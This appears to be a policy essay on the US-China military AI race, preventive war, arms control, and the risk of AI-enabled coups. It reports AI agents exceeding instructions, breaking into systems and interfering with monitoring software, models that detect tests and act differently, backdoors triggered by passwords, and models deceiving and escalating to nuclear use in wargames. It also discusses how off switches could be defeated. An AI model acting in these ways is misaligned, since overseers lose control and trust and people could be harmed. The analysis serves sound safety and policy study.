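| 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 26 |
| 4 | 26 | 30 |
| 5 | 42 | 32 |

In this invented example, the controls hold China back for more than four years and then leave it with more chips than it would have had without them. They are a good policy if the decisive period comes soon, as Amodei expects. If AGI arrives around 2050, as the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicts, they could make China stronger in the decisive period. The real effect on Huawei's growth is unknown, and the company is still very far behind Nvidia.

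### China's "intelligentized" warfare

The Chinese military describes its modernisation in three overlapping stages. It first acquired modern tanks, ships and aircraft ("mechanization"), then linked them through computer networks ("informatization"). It is now adding AI to help them sense, decide and act ("intelligentization"). In 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China should speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent weapons. A policy called military-civil fusion helps move technology from Chinese companies to the armed forces.

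China presents its military AI programme as catching up. In its 2019 defence white paper, it admitted that its armed forces were far behind the world's best and warned that a widening technological gap could leave the country open to surprise. It blamed the United States for provoking competition between major powers. It also refused to rule out using force to take Taiwan, so Taiwan has little reason to regard the programme as defensive.

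China also has a more practical reason to want AI that advises commanders. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its leaders have complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions in battle. American officers have had far more practice, and Hegseth's strategy lists the data from two decades of American operations as an advantage that no other military can copy. Good decision-support software could partly make up for Chinese officers' inexperience.

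In a 2021 paper for a United Nations arms conference, China urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. That advice suits a country that is behind, and China might not follow it if it were ahead. But Chinese officials can use Hegseth's call for "Military AI Dominance" to justify their own programme, as he can use their programme to justify his call.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

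None of this shows that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. Its 2025 "AI Plus" plan is mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious, and the founder of DeepSeek has said his goal is AGI. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, so his argument relied on a race he expected but had not observed.

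He thought the Party would notice once AI began to replace programmers and American companies spent enormous sums on it. That is reasonable, and both have since happened. But it also means that an American effort to win a race with China could cause China to start racing. The United States might be safer if it moved more slowly and gave China less reason to hurry.

Going slower would be risky if China could start a crash programme in secret. China could skip much of the work if it stole an American model. Otherwise, it would probably have to build data centres many times larger than Horinger and find the chips to fill them. Satellite images would show the construction, giving the United States some warning before the new sites were ready.

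## The case for restraint: how the race itself could cause war

A government that saw a rival building such data centres, and believed the rival would soon be able to conquer it, might prefer to fight while it could still win. A race for military AI could therefore cause a war that neither side wanted, even if the AI turned out to be much weaker than both expected.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

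Two states in this position would usually both be better off with a deal, but the rising state cannot prove that it will keep the deal once it is strong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 paper by the political scientist Robert Powell as the standard account of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information. Powell built on work by James Fearon, and a simple version of their reasoning has only two periods.

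Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 1 this year and another 1 next year. The winner of a war takes the prize in both years. The declining state would win with probability p now but only q next year, and fighting costs it d. An attack now is worth 2p − d on average. If the state waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. Next year it can expect only what it could gain by fighting then, which is q − d, or nothing if the fighting would cost more than it gained. It therefore attacks if

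2p − d > 1 + max(q − d, 0)

| Chance of winning now (p) | Chance next year (q) | Cost of war (d) | Value of attacking | Best value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Attack |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Wait |

In the third case the rival gains ground, but the declining state will still be strong enough next year to insist on a decent share. In the fourth, the declining state is already so weak that an attack is worth no more than a generous offer. But if the rival gave up only half of this year's prize, waiting would be worth 0.5, and even this weak state would attack.

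Between nuclear states, the loss from all-out war would be far above 0.5, so neither would start one under these assumptions. A limited attack is more tempting because it brings only a risk of nuclear war. Suppose nuclear war would mean a loss of 10, and "winning" means wrecking the rival's AI programme. If the attack has a 3 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, its expected loss is 0.3, and the state in the first row still attacks. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is 0.5, and the state waits.

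Nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike also make it safer for a state to wait, because they would still protect it next year. So the claim that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence is the one most likely to make a rival attack early. Fearon himself doubts the claim. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will give nobody a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence.

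### What rivals believe

The declining state has to guess q. Suppose it is unsure whether its rival's AI will work. If the AI works, q will fall to 0.1, and if not, q will stay at 0.7. With a war cost of 0.1, the state attacks if it thinks the AI is more likely than not to work, even if the AI is in fact certain to fail. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed, wrongly, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

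Such mistakes may be especially likely with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a government cannot count AI the way it counts planes and missiles, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude that they were ahead and would win. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its weapons.

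American politicians have given China reasons to expect the worst from American AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Even private research can look like a state programme to other countries. Patell and Guest cite a study which found that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

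Still, there is little sign so far that either government is close to a preventive attack. The RAND analyst Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He wrote this before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, and Chinese views could change if the acceleration continues. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

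Taiwan makes so many of the advanced chips that the risk of war may be greater there than in the United States or mainland China. A Chinese blockade or invasion would slow American AI without striking the United States. Chinese leaders might therefore think it less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation than an attack on data centres in Virginia, but they could easily be wrong.

Two other contributors to the collection that includes Fearon's essay disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes mainly from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a fast and transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because it makes companies and governments cut corners. In the two-period model, a sudden shift is worse than a gradual one because a state whose chances of winning fall slowly can keep getting acceptable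 deals. Kreps's argument works only if the shift is too fast for the rival to react, or if openness convinces the rival that it has little to fear.

### Deterring the race with sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt the training of its models, then launch cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try for a monopoly. The three argue that sabotage is easy enough that this deterrence already exists.

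Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It would also be hard to know when to attack. Even METR could give only a wide range for how fast Anthropic was progressing, and a foreign intelligence service would know less. The threat might even speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to stop them. Mazarr fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that MAIM's standing threat to strike first is the opposite of what kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither side could disarm the other.

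The objection about hundreds of sites applies more to bombing than to hacking, because a hacker might need to corrupt only one important model. But the developers could restore an earlier copy and continue. If sabotage cut a country's lead from seven months to five, it would still be ahead. Secret access to a rival's network is also useless as a threat once it is revealed.

Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that states will sabotage each other whether or not anyone calls it a strategy. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) gives them some support. In his simplest game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once he adds dangers that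 build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or its spread to others.

### Making an attack less worthwhile

A country could instead prepare to survive whatever its rivals do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new AI weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's similar plan includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, keeping spare capacity, and improving the cybersecurity of power stations and other essential services. He would combine it with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects, and with enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind.

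In the two-period model, resilience helps in two ways. Protecting the leader's data centres lowers the chance that an attack on them would work. Good defences raise the q of a state that is falling behind, so it has less to fear from waiting. In the table, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 was enough to prevent the war.

If the United States announced that its data centres would be safe from attack in three years, a frightened rival would have a reason to strike before then. Inspectors would also find it harder to locate hidden and dispersed computers, so any later agreement to limit AI would be harder to check. The defences against AI weapons avoid both problems, and the United States could share some of them with countries that fear it.

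### Proving that a leader would not conquer

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so. The obvious method is a public promise, since a government that breaks one may lose votes at home and trust abroad. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a state that dominated the world would hardly need those deals. If an aggressive leader valued conquest at 100 and a good reputation at 10, the leader would make the promise, wait, and break it.

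Intentions can also change when a new president takes office or when power makes the current one more ambitious. Patell and Guest therefore also look at "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible instead of just discouraging it. Their other ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, and designing hardware that keeps AI from having certain capabilities. The sovereignty rule would reassure China only if the United States could not quietly delete it with a software update.

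They accept that no set of promises would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. Real governments are less sure. Suppose China sees an 80 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The chance of all three is 51 percent, just above the level at which the uncertain state in the earlier example attacks. If American restraint lowered just the last figure to 60 percent, the combined chance would fall to 38 percent, and China would wait.

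That makes imperfect reassurance more useful than it first seems. It also has some precedent, since the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union could retaliate, so it was not relying on American goodwill.

### When racing pays

Other critics of the race want countries to slow down, not just promise good behaviour. Supporters of racing usually reply that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In another RAND study, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when this is true.

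In their model, two countries each choose a careful pace or a fast one. The first to reach AGI gets a reward of A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either country races, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war. Racing alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, this gain is 24.

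| What the countries do | Payoffs if the shared danger costs 10 | Payoffs if it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one races | 74 for the racer, 26 for the other | 44 for the racer, −4 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 20 each |

If the danger lowers payoffs by 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers them by 40, neither wants to race alone, and both will be careful as long as each expects the other to be. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, so mistrust can still trap them. Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, uses nuclear weapons to show the difference. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that has them can rob one that does not. Using them is usually a stag hunt, because each side prefers peace if it expects the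 other to keep it.

The belief that AI could conquer the world can turn the second game back into the first. If winning means ruling the world, and so is worth 300 instead of 100, the gain from racing alone rises from 24 to 84, which exceeds a danger of 40. If the loser soon catches up, so that losing (B) is worth 80 and winning (A) is still worth 100, the gain is only 6.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that people who favour racing misjudge both sides of this comparison. They underestimate the dangers, which include loss of control over AI, misuse by whoever controls it, and preventive war. These dangers depend on different assumptions, so dismissing one does not answer the others. People who favour racing also overestimate the gains, because getting AGI first may not let the winner dominate the losers completely. A lead of only seven months, rivals' surviving nuclear weapons and the difficulty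 of occupying a country support this second point, but it is weaker if AI improves so quickly that a few months are decisive, or if the winner wants to stay ahead of others without ruling them.

The usual reply is that a country that slows down alone may give its rival the lead. In the table, being the only careful country is the worst outcome at either level of danger, partly because Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In the example, a country whose rival is racing would do better to stay careful only if its own racing added more than 24 to the cost. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but it denies that any opponent is certain to, and argues that each country's behaviour influences the other's. China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, so the United States could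 find out whether China would accept a mutual slowdown before assuming it would refuse.

Such a slowdown is harder to sustain if AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round and each country stops cooperating for good if the other cheats. Suppose that the danger counts as a loss of 10 and that, in each year without AGI, two careful countries earn 5 each, two racers earn 3 each, and a country that races alone earns 7. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, cooperation is worth about 105 and cheating about 83, so both stay careful. If the chance is 50 percent, cooperation is worth 65 and cheating 67, and the threat of punishment no longer works because too few years are likely to remain before AGI arrives. Anyone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 therefore has more reason to fear the race, but also more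 reason to doubt that it will stop without outside pressure.

### Crises at machine speed

A war could also start without any government deciding that it needed one. If AI controls the drones and ships on both sides, the machines may fire back before anyone understands what is happening. Suppose each side answers every attack with 20 percent more force. The tenth reply is then about six times as big as the first attack. If officers take a day to approve each reply, the two governments have ten days to talk before attacks reach that size, but if machines reply within a minute, the governments have at most ten minutes.

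Stock markets have had a similar problem. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one key contract for five seconds. Opposing armed forces have no exchange that can pause both sides, and a side that stopped firing alone might lose its drones.

AI could also calm a crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that it might be less prone than people to emotion and misjudgment. But they warn that AI may overlook things people grasp intuitively, and that enemies can manipulate it.

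*AI Arms and Influence* summarises two early experiments with language models, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues let models run eight imaginary countries, and several of the models tended to escalate conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly influenced them. The models used in both studies are long out of date.

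*AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a more elaborate test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model could see the other's choice before making its own. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

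The models often tried to deceive each other. None chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly, though they sometimes reduced the violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. When both sides had a record of doing what they announced, the conflict escalated faster, the opposite of what deterrence theorists would hope for.

GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75 percent of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. GPT-5.2 was fairly passive in open-ended games, but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant that it was about to lose. A state that expects a rival's AI to overtake it faces a similar deadline. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so the percentages are rough, and developers have since released much better models. The result still suggests that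 an AI adviser that seems cautious in ordinary exercises should also be tested under deadlines.

### Whether anyone could check a limit

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman said the limits could rise as people became more confident in the safeguards. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on the same day Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

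These are proposals and voluntary steps by companies, so a foreign government would have no reason to rely on them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* that OpenAI had earlier suggested an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. The organisation would need a way to measure what it was limiting.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would be a particularly poor guide to weapons, since a model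 might be very good at finding submarines in sonar recordings but bad at predicting English.

Inspectors could test models on practical tasks instead. But Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A government could also show inspectors an ordinary model and hide a better one. Limits on computing power would be easier to check but would need regular tightening. If better methods tripled what developers could do with the same computing power each year, they could do nine times as much with it after two years.

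Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make the difference visible, for example by requiring military AI to run on distinct hardware. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products or exclude companies that refused. Making the difference visible could help limit autonomous weapons, but it would do less to control superintelligence, which would be dangerous on either kind of hardware. A limit on the total computing power used to train a model avoids the need to tell military and civilian uses apart, because it would apply whatever the model was for.

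Imperfect inspection can still make a limit worth signing. Suppose the United States and China both stop AI development at the same level, one of them secretly resumes, and inspectors find out after four months. The other can then resume four months behind, which is less than the average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models today. The cheating country would gain much more if it had far more chips, as the United States does now, so China would probably want limits on computing power as well as on the models.

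## Who would command an army of machines

The danger of war with a rival is one reason for restraint. Another is that an army of machines strong enough to conquer other countries could also overpower the country that built it. A president or a general might use it to seize power at home, or the machines might stop obeying anyone.

A coup would need far fewer machines than a conquest. Occupying a large country could take millions of robots, but a few thousand might be enough to seize a capital, and a usurper would not have to worry about nuclear retaliation. A coup could therefore become possible years before any army of machines could conquer the world, and the danger would remain even if most of the argument for conquest were wrong.

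### Why rulers need people to obey

A ruler who wants an army to fire on a crowd needs generals to pass on the order, officers to plan the operation, drivers to bring the troops and soldiers to shoot. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the victims. If an illegal order has to pass through ten people, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing, it succeeds only about 35 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if it has to pass through only one.

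Real soldiers base their decisions partly on what other soldiers do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers in a coup want to avoid fighting their own comrades, so they join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore hurry to seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already succeeded. A few early refusals can persuade everyone else that the coup will fail.

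In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

An officer's refusal doesn't always stop an order from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and its troops, including soldiers from his old command, killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. But the government still needed thousands of soldiers to obey, and with an army of machines it might have needed only a few technicians.

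### How AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. The table shows the three main dangers they describe and one safeguard they propose for each.

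| Danger | How it could lead to a coup | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Armed forces and ministries replace people with AI that puts one leader's orders first | Rules that AI must not help with a coup, whoever gives the order |
| Secret loyalty | An insider trains AI to serve him while it appears to obey the law | Independent audits of the AI and how its developers trained it |
| Exclusive access | A few officials or executives keep the most capable AI to themselves | Sharing the best AI with several separate institutions |

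A secret loyalty could be very hard to find. Suppose an insider trains a model to obey anyone who gives it a password of 12 random letters. There are about 95 quadrillion possible passwords, so an auditor who tried a million a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. The auditor would do better to examine the training data, or to look for signs of the password inside the model. If the model helps to train its successors, it might also pass the loyalty on to them.

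The third safeguard conflicts with keeping a lead over rivals. A government that lets only a few people use its best AI makes theft harder, but it also gives those few people a dangerous advantage over everyone else in the country. Elbaum's proposal to give the Pentagon exclusive use of some new models has this drawback. Sharing those models with a congressional committee and the courts' own experts would provide a check without making them public, though each extra user would give spies another target.

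In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that a drone army could have too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could operate it without anyone else's cooperation. In June 2026 he added that companies, as well as governments, could be a danger, and gave the example of the East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India. He doubts that it will be safe to entrust such capable AI fully to either. Since he also wants democracies to build large numbers of AI-powered drones, his plan is safe only if legal checks are in place before the drones are ready.

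The strongest objection to the coup argument is that armed forces will not replace all their soldiers at once. For years, human units could fight back against a few thousand robots, and generals would be reluctant to adopt machines that might arrest them. This makes an early coup harder, but a war or an arms race could push generals to automate faster than they would like. Machines could also help a coup without firing a shot, for instance by disabling the phones of every officer who might resist.

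### Whether the machines would obey

The discussion so far has assumed that the machines obey the plotters. Amodei writes that there is ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, including cases of deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking the software that tests them. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power. But he thinks some strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and may not appear in tests because models can behave differently in different circumstances.

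During 2026, AI companies reported more cases of agents exceeding their instructions in real computer systems. Some agents entered systems without authorisation, and some interfered with the software that monitored them. Many seemed to be using forbidden means to complete an assigned task or get a better score, and showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake.

These cases have little bearing on the simplest weapons. The software that steers a drone towards a marked tank does one narrow job and cannot make plans, so it may hit the wrong vehicle but will not plot against its owner. The cases are much more relevant to AI that directs a whole campaign, because it would pursue broad goals, use many tools and work for long periods without supervision. If an agent that breaks into a computer to finish its task were told to protect an airfield, it might attack a radar across a border that its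 commanders had forbidden it to cross.

A low rate of misbehaviour could still matter in a large force. If an agent exceeds its instructions once in 10,000 tasks, and an army's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, this will happen about ten times a day. Most of these violations might be trivial. Engineers can usually read an office agent's records the next morning and undo the damage, but they cannot undo a missile strike.

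Military testing would catch some of these faults, and developers may fix many of the others. No AI-controlled army is publicly known to have turned on its own side. But a government that relied on such an army would need good evidence that the machines would obey in a real war, when conditions would differ from any test and an enemy would try to confuse them.

### Obeying too much and too little

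Making machines refuse illegal orders would protect citizens from a usurper, but it could also make an army unreliable. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegal, and an AI refuses 99 percent of illegal orders and, by mistake, 1 percent of legal ones. Out of a million orders, it would correctly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse about 10,000, so officers would soon demand a way to turn the refusals off.

The armed forces could reduce this problem by programming machines to refuse only rare and extreme orders, such as an order to fire on the country's own parliament. In less clear cases, the machine could refer the order to a second officer from a different part of the chain of command. But a ruler who controlled the software could remove the rule from the whole army, perhaps with one update, whereas the Chinese army had to find another general to replace Xu.

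### Why many copies could fail together

People differ, so they rarely all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 percent chance of misreading an unusual situation, independently of the others. About ten of them will get it wrong, and their comrades can often stop them. If 1,000 drones run copies of one model and see the same thing, there may be a 1 percent chance that all of them get it wrong at once, even though the average number of mistakes is still ten.

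A secret loyalty built into the model would also spread to every copy, as would a flaw that an enemy discovered. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three different models each controlled a third of the drones, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would rise to about 3 percent, but the chance that all three failed would fall to one in a million.

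Real models would not be fully independent of one another. Their developers train them on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, and distillation makes one model resemble another. A mix of systems is also harder for soldiers to maintain, and the systems may not work well together. Still, an army is usually better off accepting more small failures to avoid a total one, because it can survive losing a third of its drones for an hour.

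### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over whether an AI company could refuse certain military uses went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but only by contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block a forbidden use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

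In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. The dates below come from the court's order and from *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth orders the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts |
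| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to agree |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a supply chain risk |
| March 3 | Hegseth makes the label official |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the label |
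| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to hear the case again |

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI can do when they wrote the surveillance laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

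Hegseth told Anthropic in private that its concerns were "understandable", but publicly accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had wanted officers to call them for permission if they needed an exception. If that is accurate, it is a good argument for the Pentagon, because waiting for a company's permission could delay the response to a missile attack.

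The California court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. It ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The court also doubted that officials feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the label became official, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

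The Washington court voted two to one to uphold a separate label under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company's good intentions do not matter if its changes to a product could stop the product from working as the Pentagon wants. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms, and warned that the next supplier would face the same threat.

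The label therefore remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20.

The judges' worries about Claude apply to other models too. At a hearing in May, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with a model from a more willing supplier, that model will not necessarily be more predictable.

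Neither ruling decided whether AI should control weapons, and a company's refusal is a weak way to prevent it. Anthropic had some influence while Claude was the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but a buyer with five suppliers can ignore one that objects. Using several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, reduces the danger of a secret loyalty but also weakens an open refusal. A law binding the Pentagon and all its suppliers would avoid this tradeoff without leaving the decision to an unelected executive.

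### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's directive requires human judgement, which a commander can exercise before launch. For example, an officer might send drones to destroy any enemy tank in one valley during the next two hours. The drones could choose individual tanks without further approval. If they could not finish within those limits, the directive would generally require them to stop or seek new instructions.

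The directive requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons, but it exempts some, including human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against a sudden or massed attack. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

These rules are better suited to preventing accidents than coups. They require officials to check that a weapon does what its commander intends, which offers little protection if the commander intends to seize power. The directive requires commanders to follow the law but relies on them and their superiors to do so. Because it is department policy, a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, and the review that Trump ordered in June may loosen it.

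### The United Nations talks

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but did not settle whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). One diplomat who favoured new laws called the result "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse". AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant countries include those that have the technology.

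The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. If the talks finish on time, the rules will be ready in late 2028, but governments will still have to ratify any treaty. By then, if the shortest forecasts are right, superhuman AI researchers will have existed for more than a year.

A treaty might also do little to prevent a coup. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots and other internal disturbances. Unless the negotiators extend it, a government could accept strict limits on autonomous weapons in war and still use them against protesters.

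### Off switches and a ban on domestic use

Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons, and the AI that coordinates them, should be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or a legal panel might hold an "off switch". Developers could also train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, but allow their use against foreign enemies.

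An off switch could stop the machines when a judge sends a signal, or whenever they fail to receive a new daily code. A usurper could defeat the first kind by blocking the signal or disconnecting the receivers. The second kind would be harder to get around if two of three institutions, such as the presidency, the supreme court and the legislature, had to approve each code. But an enemy could then disable the army by jamming the codes for a day or bombing two buildings. Making each code last a week would protect better against the enemy, but it would also give a usurper up to a week to use the machines, and a coup can succeed in a few hours.

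American nuclear weapons already require codes that stop unauthorised people from using them, but the codes don't stop the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A switch that a court could use against a president would therefore be a much larger change than it sounds. Any president might resist it, and so might generals who feared a hacker could find the code.

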